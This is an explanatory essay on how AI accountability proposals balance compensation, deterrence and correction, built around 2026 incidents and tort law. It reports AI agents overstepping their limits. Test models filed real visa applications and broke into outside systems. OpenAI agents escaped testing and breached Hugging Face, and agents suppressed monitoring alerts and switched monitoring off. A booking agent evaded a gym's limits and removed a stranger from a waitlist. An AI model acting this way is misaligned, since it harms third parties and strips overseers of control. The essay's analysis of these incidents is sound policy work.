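# Compensation, Deterrence and Correction in Proposals to Hold AI Accountable

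## The three goals and how to tell them apart

AI accountability covers the law, contracts and company practices that determine what happens when an artificial intelligence system causes harm. Proposals for it include lawsuits, fines, compulsory insurance, audits, product recalls and retraining models, and a few legal scholars would let an AI system own property and be sued. Nearly all of these proposals have one or more of three goals: making good the victim's loss (compensation), giving someone a reason not to cause harm (deterrence), and changing the system so that the harm does not recur (correction). Advocates often ask for all three together.

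The White House did so on 9 October 2026. The day before, the AI company Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had sent 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). Anthropic had set the model to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted that, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of the applications. Police in Philadelphia also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

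The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, replied with demands for the whole industry, which it said were not optional. Companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", remedy any damage, and build safeguards so that the same failures do not happen again. Anthropic in particular must offer "remediation services" to the affected organisations and to any Americans it had harmed.

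A company can do any one of these things without the others. Anthropic could publish a full account of the visa episode without changing its test arrangements. It could pay the State Department for the hours its staff spent on 20 bogus forms and publish nothing. Or it could cut its test models off from live websites without paying or telling anyone.

Deterrence is the weakest part of the statement. The task force warned that it would not tolerate late notice or inadequate corrective action, but Curi and colleagues noted that it named no penalty or means of enforcement. The warning probably has some deterrent effect, because a developer that wants government contracts has some reason to fear the government's displeasure, but that effect is hard to measure. Later steps did not strengthen it. The task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process, and three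 federal agencies then published incident practices that Hoefer describes as voluntary. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report at the end of November.

### Who is involved

In the visa case, Anthropic had trained the model, was running it and had set its task. Usually different parties do these things. The developer trains the model, the deployer puts it to use in a product or service, and the user gives that product its tasks. An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools and accounts, without a person approving each step.

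Suppose a developer sells access to a model, a property-software company builds it into an agent that collects rent, and a landlord signs up. One month the agent takes the rent twice from a tenant's account. The tenant is $1,800 short, the car payment bounces and the bank charges a fee. The tenant chose none of the three parties and may not know that the developer and the software company exist.

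American law is not yet clear about who should pay. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that a model's behaviour depends on both the developer's training and the instructions it receives later, and that few precedents divide the blame. In *Holding AI Accountable*, the legal scholar Anat Lior (2024) would assign liability to whoever had the most power to affect the agent's actions by supervising, monitoring and guiding it. She expects this to be the developer early on, and more often the operator or owner as use of the agent spreads. Where several parties shared control, she would make each liable for the whole loss.

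### Definitions and tests

Compensation is money or another remedy that restores a harmed person, as far as possible, to their position before the harm. The test is whether the harmed person receives something, how much and how soon. The tenant who gets $1,800 back after four months, but not the bank fee, has received partial compensation. The test is harder to apply to some losses. The Philadelphia police could in principle bill for the hours they spent on a false tip, but if detectives had questioned an innocent person because of it, money would be a poor substitute for whatever that person lost.

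Deterrence gives people a reason to avoid causing harm by making them expect to be worse off if they do. The test is whether anyone able to prevent the next harm expects to be worse off if it happens. A penalty on the landlord, who cannot see inside the agent, may do little except make landlords wary of software. A penalty that the developer did not foresee cannot have influenced how it trained the model. People also discount a penalty by their chance of escaping it, so even a large one can deter little if it is unlikely to be imposed.

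Correction is a change to a system, or to the organisation running it, that makes the same harm less likely to recur. Taking the system out of use counts. The test is whether the system behaves differently afterwards, and how anyone knows. That last part is harder than it looks, because AI systems often fail rarely and irregularly. If a fault appears once in N runs, a tester needs about 3N clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen below one in N. (The chance of seeing no fault in 3N runs at the old rate is (1 − 1/N)^3N, or about 5%.)

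In an earlier case, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and found that models had got into the systems of three real organisations, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Counting each incident as one run gives a rate of about one in 47,000. To show by testing alone that a retrained model had a lower rate, Anthropic would need about as many runs without an incident as the whole review covered.

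Anthropic took a quicker route and suspended every cyber test that might touch the public internet. The models had reached the internet because Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about whether access was open, and it is much easier to check whether a test machine has a connection than to check how a model will behave. But the pause covered only cyber tests, and in August the form-filling model sent its 19 visa applications to a live government website. This counts as "the same harm" only if the harm is described broadly, as a model under test acting on the real world by mistake, rather than as a break-in during a hacking exercise. On the broad description, the correction was too narrow.

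### How the goals come apart

If a consumer regulator fined the software company in the tenant's case $500,000, the company would have a reason to be careful. But the money would go to the treasury, and the tenant would still be $1,800 short.

Suppose instead that the company has liability insurance and the insurer repays the tenant within a week, including the fee. This compensates the tenant about as well as possible. But if the premium stays the same, the company may have no reason to look into the fault, and next month the agent can take someone else's rent twice. Lior, who favours liability insurance for AI, lists moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care, among its dangers. She also thinks that insurers can encourage more care by rewarding cautious customers.

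Or suppose that the developer spots the double payments in its logs, trains the model to check for an earlier withdrawal and releases the new version overnight. The fault is fixed, but the tenant is neither compensated nor told. Silent fixes are a realistic worry because people harmed by AI systems do not always know it. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July case had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

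Legal writing on AI usually names only two of these goals, compensation and deterrence. In *Governing AI Agents*, which applies the law and economics of agents and their principals to AI, Kolt (2025) writes that liability can compensate the people whom unsafe agents harm and give those who build and operate the agents an incentive to be careful. He does not list correction with these two goals, but he discusses shutting agents down as a form of enforcement and warns that this may be costly, or that a capable agent might resist. He also treats the ability to alter an agent's design or operation as a reason to make someone liable. In his account, a liable party could change the system, but whether it does so is left to the incentive.

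That omission does little damage when the wrongdoer is human, because the person who feels the threat is also the one whose conduct must change. A driver who fears a lawsuit slows down. With AI, the company faces the threat but the model acts. To change how the model acts, the company has to solve an engineering problem, which it may fail to do or may decide is not worth doing. Lior writes that the people responsible for an agent can either equip and train it better or pay damages or premiums. A company that chooses to pay has responded rationally to deterrence without correcting anything. Threatening the agent directly does not solve this problem, because AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, as Kolt points out. Building them to do so could give them a reason to resist shutdown.

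### The legal background

Three branches of law bear on AI harm. In civil law (as opposed to criminal law, not the legal tradition of continental Europe), a harmed person sues for damages or a court order. In regulatory law, a public agency sets rules in advance, inspects, and can impose fines or order a product off the market. In criminal law, the state prosecutes, must prove its case to a much higher standard than a civil claimant, and usually has to show a guilty state of mind. Civil suits are best suited to compensation, and regulators have the most direct tools for correction. But these roles overlap, since a civil court can order a company to stop doing something and a criminal court can order an offender to repay a victim.

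Most proposals for AI liability draw on tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongs outside contracts, and scholars have argued for half a century about what tort law is for. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that its main function is to reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. On this view, liability should generally fall on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. Steven Shavell modeled the incentives that liability creates mathematically in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987). He saw prevention as the distinctive purpose of liability, because people can buy insurance that compensates them for losses as well as liability does, or better.

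Ernest Weinrib argued in *The Idea of Private Law* (1995) that the goal of deterrence doesn't explain why the defendant's money should go to the plaintiff, and the goal of compensation doesn't explain why it should come from this defendant. Economists reply, reasonably, that paying victims gives them a reason to sue and saves the state the trouble of finding wrongdoers. Weinrib instead explained lawsuits through corrective justice, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. On this view, a wrongdoer owes repair to the person wronged, and the lawsuit enforces that debt. Jules Coleman defended a version of this view in *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), but allowed that a society may meet victims' losses in some other way, as New Zealand does by paying for accidental injuries out of a public scheme.

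The dispute matters in practice when an agent causes harm and nobody was obviously careless. Under Calabresi's approach, liability can still fall on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, but a believer in corrective justice has to find a wrongdoer first.

Corrective justice concerns a debt between two people, so despite its name it is different from correction, which changes the machine. Payment settles the debt even if the machine stays the same, whereas a silent fix repairs the machine but leaves the debt unpaid.

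Correction has closer parallels in criminal law. Retraining a model resembles rehabilitation, which aims to change offenders so that they no longer want or need to offend. Shutting a model down or closing its accounts resembles incapacitation, which takes away offenders' power to offend, by prison or the loss of a licence. The comparison is useful but limited. A developer can come close to putting a model through the original temptation thousands of times to see what it does, which a parole board cannot do with a prisoner. A model can also exist in many copies, so changing one may leave the others as they were.

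### Punishment and answerability

People who want AI held accountable sometimes want two further things. One is punishment for its own sake, on the view that a wrongdoer deserves to suffer whether or not any good comes of it. Penalties often punish and deter at once, and Kolt describes most of the sanctions available against human agents as doing both. Punishment for its own sake still needs separate treatment because, on this view, a deserved penalty can be right even if it compensates no victim and prevents no harm. It also requires someone who can deserve it. A reckless executive plainly can, but none of the three tests helps to answer whether software can.

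The other is answerability, the duty to explain oneself to those affected. The task force's demand for disclosure belongs here. An explanation helps with everything else, since victims cannot claim for a loss they do not know about and engineers cannot fix a fault nobody has described, but it does not guarantee any of it. In Kolt's words, monitoring identifies problems without penalising or preventing them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds the same weakness in official reporting schemes. Several jurisdictions already require incident reports, but the public learned of recent incidents, including the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, through independent researchers, government testers and the companies involved. The rules also do not reliably lead to an independent investigation or to safer systems.

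Answerability can work against deterrence, because people explain themselves more freely when they have less to fear. In November 2026, Trump's AI task force discussed ways for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). It later recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that report incidents voluntarily and in good faith, according to a summary of the plan in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This leniency applies to the targets of AI-driven attacks, who mostly did nothing wrong. Offering the same terms to the developers of the attacking models would probably bring in more reports, but it would weaken the threat meant to make those developers careful.

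## What has followed AI harms so far

Most research on AI harm is about detecting or preventing it. In *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), Xiao, Zou and colleagues counted what people did after harm occurred. They used all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies that volunteers compile mainly from news reports.

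The team first picked out 671 incidents in which somebody had taken concrete action, such as refunding customers, redesigning a product or opening an investigation that produced results. They identified ten kinds of response in a random sample of 200 of these, and found no new kinds in 20 more incidents. They then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to look for each kind of response in all 1,060 incidents. Judged against human coders on 200 incidents, it identified the responses correctly 87% of the time.

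Xiao and colleagues grouped the ten responses under four goals. Acknowledgement makes the harm visible, and attribution establishes who is responsible for it. Remedy imposes a consequence or offers redress, and reform changes products, organisations or laws to prevent future harm. They found acknowledgement in 54% of incidents, attribution in 47%, remedy in 25% and reform in 20%. One incident can count towards several goals.

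These goals do not correspond exactly to compensation, deterrence and correction. Acknowledgement and attribution mostly serve answerability, and remedy includes some of each, so the individual responses are more informative than the totals.

| Response | Incidents | Share | Goal in Xiao and colleagues | Closest of the three goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51.0% | Acknowledgement | None (answerability) |
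| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% | Attribution | None (answerability) |
| Start of legal action | 176 | 16.6% | Attribution | Depends on the outcome |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.4% | Remedy | Correction |
| Fine, criminal charge, ban or dismissal | 114 | 10.8% | Remedy | Mostly deterrence |
| Design change | 112 | 10.6% | Reform | Correction |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% | Acknowledgement | None (answerability) |
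| Change of law or company policy | 79 | 7.5% | Reform | Correction, if the company changes |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% | Remedy | Compensation |
| End of a product or feature | 47 | 4.4% | Reform | Correction |

Of the 25% of incidents counted as having a remedy, only 65, or 6.13% of all incidents, brought victims money or other material redress. Most of the rest involved penalties or withdrawn products.

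The totals also depend a good deal on how responses are grouped. An earlier preprint by Xiao and colleagues counted removals and recalls as reform, which made remedy 15% and reform 28% with the same underlying counts. Because remedy then included only penalties and compensation, its total shows how often the two coincided. Penalties appeared in 114 incidents and compensation in 65, which would total 179 incidents if they never overlapped. But 15% of 1,060 is about 159, so only around 20 incidents led to both.

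Regulators and other government bodies imposed the penalties in 101 of the 114 incidents. AI companies provided the compensation in 53 of 65 and made the design changes in 109 of 112. They typically did so at their own discretion, with no outsider checking the result. The sums differed widely. The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, while a Milan court awarded €3,800 to an entrepreneur whose reputation had suffered from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

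The chance that a person harmed by AI gets paid could be higher or lower than 6.13%. The repository over-represents prominent cases, where a company has most reason to respond, so victims of obscure harms may do worse. But confidential settlements and silent fixes go unreported in the press, so the true rates of compensation and correction could be higher. Few of the lawsuits had been resolved when the team did its count, and some may pay out later. The model's errors also matter more for a rare response than for a common one. If it wrongly recorded compensation in just 2% of the incidents that had none, about 20 of the 65 incidents counted as compensated would be mistakes. Statements probably do far outnumber payments, since no plausible error would close the gap between 541 and 65.

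### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to California's later complaint, summarised in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

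Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agents they were. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said the intruders had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but it had found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. Stanciuc reports California's claim that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its own monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and its staff linked the activity to the attack the next day and notified Hugging Face. Either way, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion first and already made it public.

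### What Hugging Face asked for and received

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, met OpenAI executives and made his requests public on 25 July. He asked OpenAI to release the agents' records for researchers to study and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to building cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* a few days later.

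On 31 July, Hugging Face's Delangue told CNN that he was having "good conversations" with OpenAI. In *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (2026), Novak suggested that Delangue was hinting his company was too small to fight a leading AI developer in court. No payment has come to light since, nor has a lawsuit by Hugging Face.

Even if OpenAI had agreed to everything, little of it would have been compensation in the strict sense. Releasing the records is a form of answerability. The computing power was meant to help the community of developers around Hugging Face resist future attacks, and Delangue did not tie the $100 million to what the intrusion had cost. His company did have costs. Its staff worked around the clock, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. The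 company did not say in its disclosure how much this work cost.

Hugging Face did get some help in kind. OpenAI (2026) said in its incident updates that it was assisting with the forensic work and had added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work. Hugging Face had lacked such access when it first tried to analyse the attack log with commercial AI models, whose safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. It had to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. Containment was already under way when OpenAI made contact, so the access will be more useful against future attacks.

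The Next Web suggested that OpenAI might refuse to pay $100 million because the payment would set a price for a kind of accident that is likely to happen again. That precedent is an equally good reason for other people to want the payment, because deterrence depends on a price known in advance.

The outlet was less convincing on what OpenAI owed. It argued that a truly autonomous attack might justify a fund for the whole field, whereas a badly configured test environment would call only for an apology. In law, the badly configured environment is usually worse for the company, because negligence claims require proof that someone failed to take reasonable care, and an engineer's careless mistake is the ordinary basis for one. An escape that nobody could have foreseen is harder to sue over.

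Hugging Face's bargaining position changed in September, when the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would buy the company for $12.9 billion. The deal largely removes the worry about Hugging Face's size. But OpenAI has been a major customer of Nvidia's (Fortune, 2026), so Nvidia may have commercial reasons not to pursue the matter.

Other victims have less leverage than Delangue. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and California alleges that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. An employee whose birth date appeared in an agent's log probably cannot get a meeting with OpenAI's executives, as Delangue could, and may have no measurable loss to claim for.

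### Lawsuits and the threat of penalties

The first pressure on OpenAI was commercial. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) argued in early August that OpenAI's handling of the incident would probably affect the opening price. If so, this could be a strong deterrent, because executives and employees stood to make large sums from the sale. But so many things affect a share price that nobody could isolate the cost of one intrusion, and a company can reduce that cost through better public relations as well as better safety.

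Legal pressure built more slowly. Fifteen state attorneys general sent a letter about the incident, which carried no penalty. Members of Congress proposed a kill-switch bill. Then, on 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI sued over its AI models hacking Hugging Face*. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

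The nonprofit's central claim is that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. Fortune described the law as unclear on whether the agents count as an extension of the company or as separate entities. If a court accepted the claim, every developer would know more about what to expect after a similar incident, which would have some deterrent value. The remedy in the headline, an order to stop the agents from hacking again, is a form of correction.

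California's suit is much broader. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its testing. He also alleges that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning that they unreasonably interfere with the community's safety or comfort. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This reasoning resembles Calabresi's in that it puts the cost on the party best able to avoid the accident.

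Together, the remedies Bonta wants cover all three goals. For correction, he is asking for an injunction, a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices. He also wants restitution, which would return money to people and organisations that lost it, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

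Two of these remedies fit the facts awkwardly. Restitution works best for a customer who paid for something and was deceived, but Hugging Face lost staff time and some of its privacy, which a court cannot simply hand back. Any profits from the model mainly responsible are hard to determine, because OpenAI says it was a research prototype that it never meant to release. Bonta may have a stronger claim to profits if he can link them to OpenAI's testing practices as a whole.

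The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions. If each one counted as a violation, at $2,500 per violation, the total would be $44 million for each defendant. Bonta's complaint also mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing, and 80 violations would come to only $200,000. If the court instead counted each user OpenAI misled as a violation, a million users would bring the total to $2.5 billion.

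Of these figures, $44 million is closest to the intrusion itself, and it is small for OpenAI. Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, said in January 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion, a rate at which it takes in $44 million in about 19 hours. A company that expected to lose such a case half the time would treat the threat as a cost of $22 million, which is unlikely to change how it schedules its tests. The per-user count would be more likely to change that, but a developer cannot plan around a penalty that might be $200,000 or $2.5 billion. Neither suit had produced a reported ruling by early December.

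OpenAI replied that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. As a complaint about fairness, this is reasonable. Anthropic's models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests, and other large developers made similar disclosures after OpenAI's, according to CPO Magazine. But it is a weak defence, since a company can be careless in the same way as its competitors. Suing one company may be enough to deter the others if they expect to be sued next.

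A more serious worry is that the suit may discourage companies from being candid. OpenAI gave the attorney general's office the figure of more than 80 incidents, which is now evidence against the company. Bonta says that OpenAI otherwise obstructed his investigation and answered his subpoena mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted documents. If courts punish companies more for what they admit than for what they withhold, developers have a reason to look less closely at their own logs.

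### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI did far more about correction than about compensation. By 28 July it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. Quarantining a model is a reliable fix when the developer holds all the copies, and OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product to do it. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an already released model, had also played a smaller part in the intrusion. For models like that one, OpenAI relied on tighter test environments and closer monitoring.

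OpenAI also slowed its research. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it planned to release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold after the pause ended. OpenAI also began to require automated monitoring of a model's reasoning and actions whenever a model at least as capable as Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The monitoring and delays together may well have cost the company more than $44 million.

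OpenAI also said it was rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible, because many of the agents had taken extreme measures on test questions that none of its models had ever solved. It wrote clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop a run. One of its teams had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not learn how significant it was.

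How well these corrections work is less certain. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring system would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. But it had already used its investigation to make the monitors better at spotting this behaviour, so they should do well on this incident, and the result is little evidence of how they would do on the next one. Evidence on the public safeguards is somewhat stronger. In a test that OpenAI built after the intrusion, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI had left such protections off during the original tests to measure the models' full capabilities. Any developer that tests for dangerous abilities faces the same trade-off between measuring them fully and keeping protections on, and better isolation only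 partly removes it.

It is also hard to know what prompted the changes. OpenAI had announced most of them by 26 August, a month before the nonprofit sued and almost three months before California did, so neither suit can have caused them directly, though OpenAI's lawyers may have expected the suits. According to Fortune (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also determined that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, posed a critical cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI's own safety policy committed it to pausing development at that point. If that account is right, a rule the company had already set for itself helped prompt the kind of changes that people usually hope deterrence will produce.

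A company can also abandon rules it has set for itself. OpenAI published a technical report and commissioned an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but neither obliges it to keep a training run on hold or to keep paying for monitoring once attention moves elsewhere. Bonta's request for an injunction matters most here, because a court could make voluntary steps mandatory and punish OpenAI for dropping them. The court would still have to decide which steps to order. Requiring monitoring alone might not be enough, because OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

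## Lawsuits that make victims whole

A nonprofit and a state brought the two suits over the Hugging Face intrusion, and neither was an organisation whose systems the agents had entered. Compensation usually depends on the victim suing. A victim who sues outside a contract normally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty, that the defendant was careless or sold a defective product, that this caused the harm, and that the law compensates the kind of loss they suffered. Even a victim who proves all of this is compensated only if the defendant can pay.

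The Trump administration is relying on lawsuits to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

### The fitness class case

A small case from Australia shows how many ways a claim can fail. In August 2026 the broadcaster ABC News reported that a man it called Andrew had asked his AI agent to book his morning workouts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model operate a person's accounts, and the model was reportedly Anthropic's Claude. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent got around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. When Andrew, who was fourth on a waitlist, asked whether the agent could move him up, it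 removed the customer in first place and told him he was now third. It then found that it could not put the customer back.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* says the agent bumped someone from the class. The agent's messages, which Information Age quotes, mention only the waitlist, so the loss was probably smaller. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and many people doubted his story. But even as a hypothetical, it is a good test of the law because the agent harmed a stranger in a way its user had not approved.

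The displaced customer could try to sue Andrew, OpenClaw's developers, Anthropic, the gym or the company that supplied the booking software. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* found little settled law on which of them, if any, would be liable.

Her simplest claim is against the gym, because she has a contract with it. Australian consumer law requires businesses to provide services with due care and skill, and a booking system that lets one customer remove another from a waitlist probably doesn't meet that standard. But a place on a waitlist is only a chance of getting into a class, and the gym's terms may promise no more. She has no contract with Andrew, OpenClaw's developers or Anthropic, so she would have to sue them in tort.

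### Negligence

Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care, and a person who sues for it must first show that the defendant owed them a duty to take that care. Courts readily accept a duty to avoid physically injuring others. They are much more reluctant to find a duty to avoid causing financial loss, because one mistake can cause small losses to an almost unlimited number of people. Lawyers would call the displaced customer's loss purely economic, because she was not injured and her property was not damaged.

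Australian courts make exceptions, as in *Perre v Apand* (1999), where the High Court let potato growers recover lost sales from a company that had supplied diseased seed to a neighbouring farm. The company knew that nearby growers would lose an export market if the disease appeared, and the growers had no way to protect themselves. The displaced customer could not protect herself either, and Andrew must have known that moving up the queue meant moving ahead of someone else. She would find it harder to show that Anthropic or OpenClaw's developers should have had gym members in mind.

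Next she has to prove carelessness, and there are few agreed standards for judging it when AI agents are involved. Eastland found few American precedents on how careful developers have to be. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), responded to the gym story within a day. It advised people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve what they do, particularly when other users may be affected. Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, but Andrew did not review the step that removed a stranger. A court would judge him by what a reasonable person knew beforehand, and few people read government guidance before using an agent for such a task.

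The case against Anthropic depends on which model Andrew used. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that nobody had specified the model, and that the latest models from the top developers usually refuse to behave like this. If Andrew used a current model, the customer could argue that Anthropic had failed to meet a standard its competitors meet. If he used an old one, Anthropic could answer that it had already fixed the problem and that he should have upgraded.

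The defendant responsible for the booking software had nothing to do with the AI, but its carelessness is the easiest to prove. Niusha Shafiabady, an IT professor at Australian Catholic University, said the system reportedly had no checks on who could cancel whose booking. Such checks were standard long before AI agents existed.

Pearson (2026) argues that AI models are too unpredictable and complex for ordinary people to manage, and that shielding end users from negligence claims would work better than existing law. This makes sense for someone whose agent does something bizarre after a harmless request, but less sense for Andrew's second request, which was to get ahead of other people.

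The agent told Andrew in a message that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", which makes causation unusually easy to prove for anyone who has that message. Andrew has it, but the customer does not. She would have seen only that her name had disappeared. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, warns that people harmed by AI may struggle to notice that a system was involved, let alone prove it.

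The last problem is that her loss is small. If a class costs A$25 and the first person on the waitlist gets in four times out of five, she has lost a chance worth A$20, which is probably less than the fee for filing a claim. Her annoyance would not increase the damages, since negligence law generally compensates emotional harm only when it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness.

### Product liability and strict liability

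Suppose instead that the agent had removed someone from the queue for a hospital scan, and the delay let a treatable cancer spread. The patient would have a physical injury, so the duty would be easier to establish and the damages could reach millions. Andrew would probably be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages awarded. The patient would want to sue one of the companies instead, and it would matter a great deal whether she had to prove the company was careless.

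Product liability is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defective product. The Australian Consumer Law counts computer software as goods and makes manufacturers liable when goods are less safe than people are generally entitled to expect, however careful the manufacturer was. An agent that deletes strangers' medical appointments would probably fail that test. It is harder to say whether a model that runs on Anthropic's computers is a product or a service. Either way, these rules would not help the gym customer, because they cover injury and property damage but not a missed workout.

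American courts have begun to treat AI as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. But when a plaintiff claims a design is defective, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. In practice this is close to asking whether the maker was careless, and plaintiffs need expert witnesses who can say how else the company could have trained the model.

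Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Courts in the United States impose it on a few activities, such as blasting with explosives. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law courts are unlikely to extend it to AI makers, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Usefulness matters because the traditional American test weighs an activity's value to the community against its dangers. Strict liability is even less promising in Australia, where the High Court absorbed the main common-law rule into negligence in 1994, so a claimant would probably need a new statute.

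The best argument on the other side is in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, where Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at the firm Carter Ledyard, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm third parties. The newer American test for strict liability, in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, similarly covers activities that remain highly dangerous to people even when everyone takes reasonable care, provided they are not in common use. AI agents may meet the first condition, at least in some settings, but they become less likely to meet the second as more businesses adopt them.

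Under Calo's view, the patient has to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. The legal scholar Anat Lior thinks this is easier than it sounds. When a self-driving car runs a red light, she told Axios, a court can reasonably infer fault from the event, without seeing the data inside the system. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself".

The strength of the inference depends on how often careful developers' systems do the same thing. Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer was careless. If careless developers' agents delete strangers' appointments ten times as often as careful developers' agents do, learning of the deletion should raise that chance to about 71%, enough for the patient to win a civil case. If they do it only twice as often, the chance rises to 33% and the patient loses. Lior's example works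 because a well-made car should almost never run a red light. Nobody has comparable figures for agents, and if Hawthorne's worry is right, the ratio may be low. When several companies are behind one agent, the patient would also have to show which of them was careless.

### The European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses several of these problems for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product even when it runs in the cloud, which settles the question the patient in Australia would face. It makes the company that develops an AI system liable as a manufacturer, and a company that substantially modifies the system can become liable too. Free, open-source software developed outside a business is exempt, so OpenClaw's volunteers would probably be exempt, but a company that built OpenClaw into a commercial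 product would not.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but she gets help with the evidence. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The last presumption makes Lior's red-light inference a legal rule.

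The court presumes causation when a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. If the technology is so complex that the claimant would face excessive difficulty proving her case even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once she shows that it is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

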